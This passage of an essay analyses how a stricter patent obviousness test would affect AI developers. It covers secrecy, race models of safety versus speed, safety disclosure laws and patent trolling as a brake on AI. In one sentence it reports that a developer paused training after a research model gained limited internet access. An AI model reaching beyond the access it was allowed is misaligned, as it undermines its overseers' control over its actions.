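Chips are the clearest exception to the preference for secrecy. A competitor can buy a chip and take it apart, and the design stays in use long enough for a patent to matter. The start-up Singular Computing accused Google of using its patented designs in Google's AI chips. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Google's lawyer told the court that Singular had asked for up to $7 billion. Google denied copying anything, and they settled during the trial for an undisclosed sum. OpenAI acquired sixteen chip patents with Rain and has applied for one on chip packaging.

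Companies also collect patents so that they can countersue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) notes that OpenAI's pledge leaves it free to do this. The threat works well against a rival with its own products, but it is much less useful against the kind of plaintiff that has recently sued AI developers. In July 2026, the University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic over patents on neural networks inspired by neuroscience, according to OECD's *University of Tennessee Sues Anthropic for AI Patent Infringement* (2026). Anthropic has little to countersue for, because a research foundation doesn't sell competing products. On November 12, a little-known Texas company sued both OpenAI and Anthropic over five patents, according to Hetzscholdt's *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

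In such cases developers would benefit from a strict obviousness test, because they are trying to get patents cancelled. But the Texas company's applications date to 2015 and 2016, so the defendants will need prior art from before then, such as the attention mechanism that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published in 2014.

Patents can also help small companies raise money. Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist compared American start-ups whose first patent applications went by chance to lenient or strict examiners. Getting the patent raised a start-up's chance of receiving venture capital in the next three years by 47 percent. Their data predate the current AI boom, and investors don't demand patents from the largest developers. According to PatentVest, OpenAI raised about $122 billion in March 2026 with fewer than fifty patent families that it had filed itself. A start-up selling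 an AI tool for factories lacks OpenAI's reputation and may still need to show investors something that a larger company can't simply copy.

### What safety laws make public

Developers that avoid patents still have to disclose some information under safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish. A patent applicant must explain how to make and use the invention but need not say whether it is safe. Readers of a safety framework may learn which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but not how to build the model.

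*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes broader standard disclosures to help insurers, investors and customers judge risk. These include how a developer obtains data, allocates computing power and tests its models against attack. Developers now keep some of this information secret, and the paper acknowledges a trade-off between disclosure and intellectual property. A developer could still keep a training method secret, since SB 53 doesn't require its publication and no law requires anyone to apply for a patent.

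## What a higher bar would do to a race between AI developers

Developers can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it, so a stricter obviousness test would affect race dynamics (the pressure to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead) mainly by changing whether developers patent their methods, keep them secret or publish them. No study seems to have measured that effect. Neither models of AI races nor studies of patents cover both subjects, so any account of how one affects the other relies on inference.

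### One training method, three choices

Suppose developer A uses its own AI to find a training method that saves it $20 million a month in computing costs. A better method will replace it after two years, so A saves $480 million in total. While no rival has the method, A's lead is worth another $10 million a month, because A can charge less or train larger models than its competitors.

Keeping the method secret is worth $120 million to A if rivals need 12 months to rediscover it, but only $20 million if their own AI finds it in 2 months.

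If A publishes the method at once, it gives up its whole lead, but it may find hiring easier, and nobody else can patent the method afterwards. Publishing costs A $120 million in the first case and $20 million in the second, so A also loses less by publishing when others would soon rediscover the method.

A patent is harder to value than secrecy. Suppose A pays for fast examination and the office grants and publishes the patent in month 10. Until then A has the same lead as under secrecy. Over the remaining 14 months the patent could be worth up to $140 million, but only if a court would uphold it and A can prove what a rival does inside its own data centres. If the chance that a court would uphold it is 50 percent and the chance that A can prove the rival's use is 20 percent, the patent is worth $14 million on average over those months. If a stricter test cuts the chance that a court would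 uphold it to 10 percent, that value falls to about $3 million.

| Value of A's lead, in millions of dollars | Rivals need 12 months | Rivals need 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 120 | 20 |
| Patent, lenient test | 114 | 34 |
| Patent, strict test | 103 | 23 |
| Published at once | 0 | 0 |

When rediscovery takes a year, A prefers secrecy under either test, so raising the bar changes nothing. When rediscovery takes two months, A would choose a patent under the lenient test. Under the strict test, the patent's advantage over secrecy shrinks to $3 million, which legal fees could use up. The stricter test then costs A about $11 million, or 2 percent of what the method earns it. A would probably have developed the method anyway for the $480 million, so the patent would also fail the cost condition.

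Fast rediscovery by rivals makes secrecy less useful to A, and it is also evidence that the method was obvious. A therefore wants a patent most when it is least likely to deserve one. But this evidence may be hidden, because rivals who found the method may have kept it secret too, and then nobody will learn of it until a lawsuit forces them to hand over records. Rivals may also have used unreleased models, in which case their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary worker could do with public tools.

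Rediscovery will take some rivals longer than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, predicts that AI will speed up fields where a computer can check the results more than fields that need laboratories. It also predicts that the cost of generating ideas will approach zero, leaving testing as the bottleneck. Training methods fall between these two kinds of field, because an AI agent can try an idea cheaply on a small model, but only a large, expensive run will confirm that it works at full scale. The rival that needs two months is therefore likely to be another frontier developer, while a start-up might need the full year.

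### The classic patent race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which identical firms each decide at the start how much to spend on research, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but does not guarantee it. Because each firm ignores how its spending hurts its rivals' chances, every firm spends more than would be best for the group, and too many firms enter the race.

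The table applies Loury's model to a prize of $100 million and an interest rate of 5 percent. A firm that spends *x* million dollars is assumed to make the discovery at a rate of 0.1√*x* per year, so a firm that spent $25 million would wait two years on average.

| | Spending per firm | Total spending | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that coordinate | $2.8 million | $5.6 million | 36 months |
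| Two firms that race | $12.4 million | $25 million | 17 months |
| Five firms that race | $7.8 million | $39 million | 9 months |
| Two firms that race for half the prize | $6.2 million | $12 million | 24 months |

When five firms race instead of two, each spends less, but the invention comes sooner. With two firms, halving the prize halves their spending and delays the invention by seven months.

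Dasgupta and Stiglitz came to a similar conclusion in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980). Competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society, and firms may work too fast on projects that are too unadventurous.

It is less clear that weaker patents would cure this. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*, studied two firms that can switch from a traditional research method to a new one that may not work. If one firm is better at using the new method, the firms duplicate too much of each other's work on it under any level of patent protection, but not without patents. But *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which competing firms may overspend on research even when they can't keep the results to themselves.

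In these models, firms move "too fast" when their extra spending exceeds the value of getting the invention earlier. The models don't include the risk that a firm causes an accident by hurrying, which is the main worry about AI.

### Races in which speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race that can end in disaster. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project succeeds. If it fails, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

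The teams choose their safety levels in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing its level alone. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
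|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but they show that ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. Whether knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own reduces the danger depends on the other numbers. When all capabilities are known, the leader chooses a level of safety in proportion to its lead. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

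In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins, questioning the assumption that the best score always does. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance counts. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6 and 98 percent at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

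They also found that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer than private knowledge does, unless decisiveness is high. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In the example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only above a decisiveness of about 6. Their historical cases are mixed. In the late 1950s the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4, when it had 40 itself. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed a close race and made the Americans speed up.

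Openness therefore does not always lower the risk. It is also doubtful how far these results apply to patents, because they concern knowledge of how capable a rival is. A patent application describes a technique and is usually published a year and a half after filing, so readers learn little from it about how far ahead the applicant is today.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In this model, each firm shifts money from safety to speed as more firms compete. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part,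 so it may as well try to win.

One relevant experiment with people is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. Players did choose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind. These findings were exploratory, the effect of position was statistically significant in only one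 of the two fullest analyses, and the players were not running companies. Still, the results fit the common claim that falling behind makes developers careless.

### A smaller prize for being first

If a higher bar makes patents harder to get, the winner of a race gains slightly less. In Loury's model, this slows the race roughly in proportion to the loss. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it lowers *e*, because winning has slightly less advantage over losing, and the risk also falls.

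Hunt gives a reason to expect the reverse. A higher bar can draw more firms into a fast-moving industry, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make the race riskier. But Hunt's model leaves out lead time and secrecy, which frontier developers mostly rely on.

Either effect is probably tiny. In the example above, the stricter test cost A at most $11 million. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about eleven thousand times as much. Its investors were presumably paying for expected product revenue, and the company needs the money far more for computing power and staff than for patents. If patents made up 1 percent of the difference between winning and losing, abolishing them would lower *e* from 1 to 0.99. With two teams that each know only their own capability, and a maximum capability of 1, the risk of disaster would fall from 66.7 to 66.5 percent.

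Other policies affect the difference between winning and losing the race much more strongly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. Such a promise would cover most of what a winner gains, whereas the obviousness test affects only the part that depends on patents.

Developers give other reasons for slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed its next large training run to improve security and alignment (how well a model's aims match what people intend). OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused some training in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The companies may have left other pressures out of these public explanations.

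### More secrecy

A higher bar should lead to more secrecy, though the best evidence for this, from small companies after *Alice*, is indirect.

More secrecy about methods would slow followers and make developers repeat each other's work. Its effect on safety is uncertain. A developer that can't see what a rival has found may overestimate the rival and hurry, as the United States did over Soviet missiles. It may also fail to notice that the race is close, and so not hurry. Developers that reveal nothing about their training methods still often reveal roughly how capable their models are, by releasing them for anyone to test.

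Secrecy more clearly harms outsiders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. If that is right, secrecy and racing occur together partly because racing causes secrecy, and patent law has little effect on either.

A higher bar would add little secrecy about training methods, because frontier developers already patent so few of them. In the example, a higher bar changes A's choice only if rivals rediscover the method quickly, and in that case the secret lasts two months. The change would be largest at Google, which files far more patent applications on training than OpenAI or Anthropic. It may also affect small companies that sell AI tools more than it affects the leading developers.

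### Freer copying by followers

When an invention is visible in the product, or a developer publishes the method, a higher bar would mainly let competitors copy it without a licence. It would tend to increase secrecy around inventions that outsiders can't see.

Galasso and Schankerman's results for computers and electronics suggest that copying can speed up the followers. But few AI patents hold anyone back now. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026) counts more than 32,000 American patents granted in 2025 in the class that covers machine learning, up from 426 in 2008, but only 53 related lawsuits filed in 2025. It predicts many more suits, since litigation usually lags behind new products. The bar for obviousness will matter more if those suits are filed.

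Defendants would then welcome a strict test. BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, complains that someone can extort money from an AI company or its customers with a patent that would never hold up in court. Getting rid of such patents would save developers some money and probably speed them up a little.

Whether faster followers make the race more dangerous depends on the model. If all developers know each other's capabilities, a smaller lead means less safety, as with the leader whose lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that compete over risky technologies, a laggard with low capability doesn't use the technology until it has caught up with the leader, and copying could help it catch up sooner. The experiment suggests that copying could instead make the race safer, because players who had fallen behind took more risks, and copying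 would leave fewer developers far behind.

A's method also saves computing power, so a follower that copies it can do more with the same budget. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. With few firms, the extra resources may go partly into safety and lower the risk, but with many firms they raise it. Nobody knows whether today's industry has few enough firms for extra resources to lower the risk.

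Patents might occasionally help developers avoid a race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A leader could share a patented method under a licence that ends if the laggard breaks its promise, but it can't take back a secret once it has shared it. A higher bar would remove the licensing option for inventions that would then count as obvious, though no AI developer is known to have used a patent this way.

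### Unreleased models and the ordinary worker

If courts assume the skilled person has public AI tools, inventions that only a stronger model could find will still qualify for patents. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that can find inventions six months before the best public model can. Courts will judge every application it files in those six months against a skilled person without such a model. Public tools that catch up after the filing date don't count against the patent, so a six-month lead can give the developer nearly twenty years of legal protection.

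Under a lenient test, A's customers could patent many of the things they find with its public model. Under a strict test, they lose those patents but A keeps its own, so the total number of patents falls, A's share rises, and the reward for having the best model grows. Abbott similarly predicted an arms race to build machines that outdo the standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) also warns that machines able to do science could concentrate scientific power, though it is not about patents.

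Examiners would have trouble noticing how easily A's model had produced an invention. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) points out that in most countries applicants need not explain how they made an invention. One that took A's model ten minutes may look brilliant to an examiner who compares it with what public tools can do. Ni raises a similar concern about private data in drug research.

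A would also have a reason to delay releasing its model, because release makes the skilled person more capable and A's next applications harder to defend. Sales are a stronger reason to release it. If the model would earn $500 million a month from customers and another month of private use would yield patents worth $5 million, A will release it. A might delay release if the model were specialised and had few customers, such as one that designs materials.

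For training methods, even this advantage may disappear. Most people who work on frontier training are employed by a handful of developers, all of which may have strong internal models. A court could decide that a worker of ordinary skill in that field has access to one, or that a confidential tool is never ordinary. The statute refers only to ordinary skill in the relevant art, and no court seems to have considered the question.

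The effect is therefore likely to be largest outside AI training, in chips, materials and medicines, where inventions stay useful for years and a patent owner can detect copying. In those fields, it could noticeably increase what a developer earns from being ahead. The size of the effect depends on how far, and for how long, unreleased models outperform public ones, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of that gap.

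### One method, several countries

A patent applies only in the country that grants it. Suppose American courts assume the skilled person has AI and reject A's method as obvious, while another country keeps the older standard and grants the patent. American rivals can then use the method freely at home. Developers in the other country need A's permission to train there, unless they rent computing power abroad. If the countries swap standards, American developers need permission instead. Either way, developers everywhere can read the description once either office publishes it, so a single country with a low bar can prompt disclosures that benefit other countries.

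This gives governments that worry about a race between countries a reason to prefer a high bar at home, because it frees their own developers from one another's patents. The reason is weaker if those patents are hard to enforce, and outsiders in any country can rarely detect the use of a patented training method.

In Hunt's model, even without a race, the best bar is higher in a country whose economy depends more on fast-moving industries, and a common international standard may speed up innovation in some countries and slow it in others. By that reasoning, the United States should adopt a stricter test than a country with mostly slow-moving industries. Hunt left out trade between countries, so the model can't show what happens when developers in different countries compete for the same customers.

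### Patents as a brake

Some people would like to use patents to slow AI down. *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests inventing a dangerous technology first, patenting it and suing anyone who uses it. The post's example is Flash Attention, a faster way to run the attention calculations in a transformer. If an activist held the patent on that technique, language models would be slower and less profitable, and fewer researchers might work on them. The post concedes that a patent lasts only twenty years and that an exemption for research may protect academics.

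A commenter raised the more serious objection that activists who sued AI developers might push them to build up defensive patents, and so to disclose inventions they now keep secret. The author found this convincing enough to give up the idea for AI. The commenter also thought activists would need hundreds of millions of dollars before developers took notice.

In another discussion, *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, someone who works on AI and holds software patents said that a patent is useful only if rivals cannot get around it with a small change and its owner can detect that they use it. Owners usually cannot detect rivals' use of patented training methods. Even an owner who wins in court has no automatic right to an order that stops the infringement, as the Supreme Court held in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). Owners who make no product have since found such orders hard to get,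 and an activist who received royalties instead would only make AI a little more expensive.

So far, even patents on basic techniques seem to have done little to slow the field. In 2017 Techdirt's *Stupid Patent Of The Month* warned that Google could stop everyone else from using dropout, a common way of training neural networks, until 2032. Developers have kept using it, and Google has apparently not sued any of them.

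A higher bar would further weaken patents as a way to slow AI development. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested patenting untested ideas in large numbers, so that activists would not have to advance the technology themselves. Those patents would be the most vulnerable if the obviousness test assumed a skilled person with AI, because a public model can list such ideas in minutes. Anyone who wants to slow AI with patents should therefore prefer the lenient test, even though it also helps ordinary patent trolls.

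Schmit, Doerr and Wagner proposed a related scheme in the journal *Science*, and the forum post *How to troll for good* summarises it. Developers would release their work under licences whose conditions also apply to anything built from it, as some open-source software licences do. A single body would enforce the conditions. The three call this body a "troll for good" in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). It could fine violators, warn about harmful models or recall them, and reward whistleblowers. The obviousness test would not affect the licences to the extent that they rest on copyright. One reader of the summary doubted the scheme would trouble the largest companies and feared it would hurt only start-ups. A developer in a hurry could also avoid the scheme by building on its own work and never accepting the licence.
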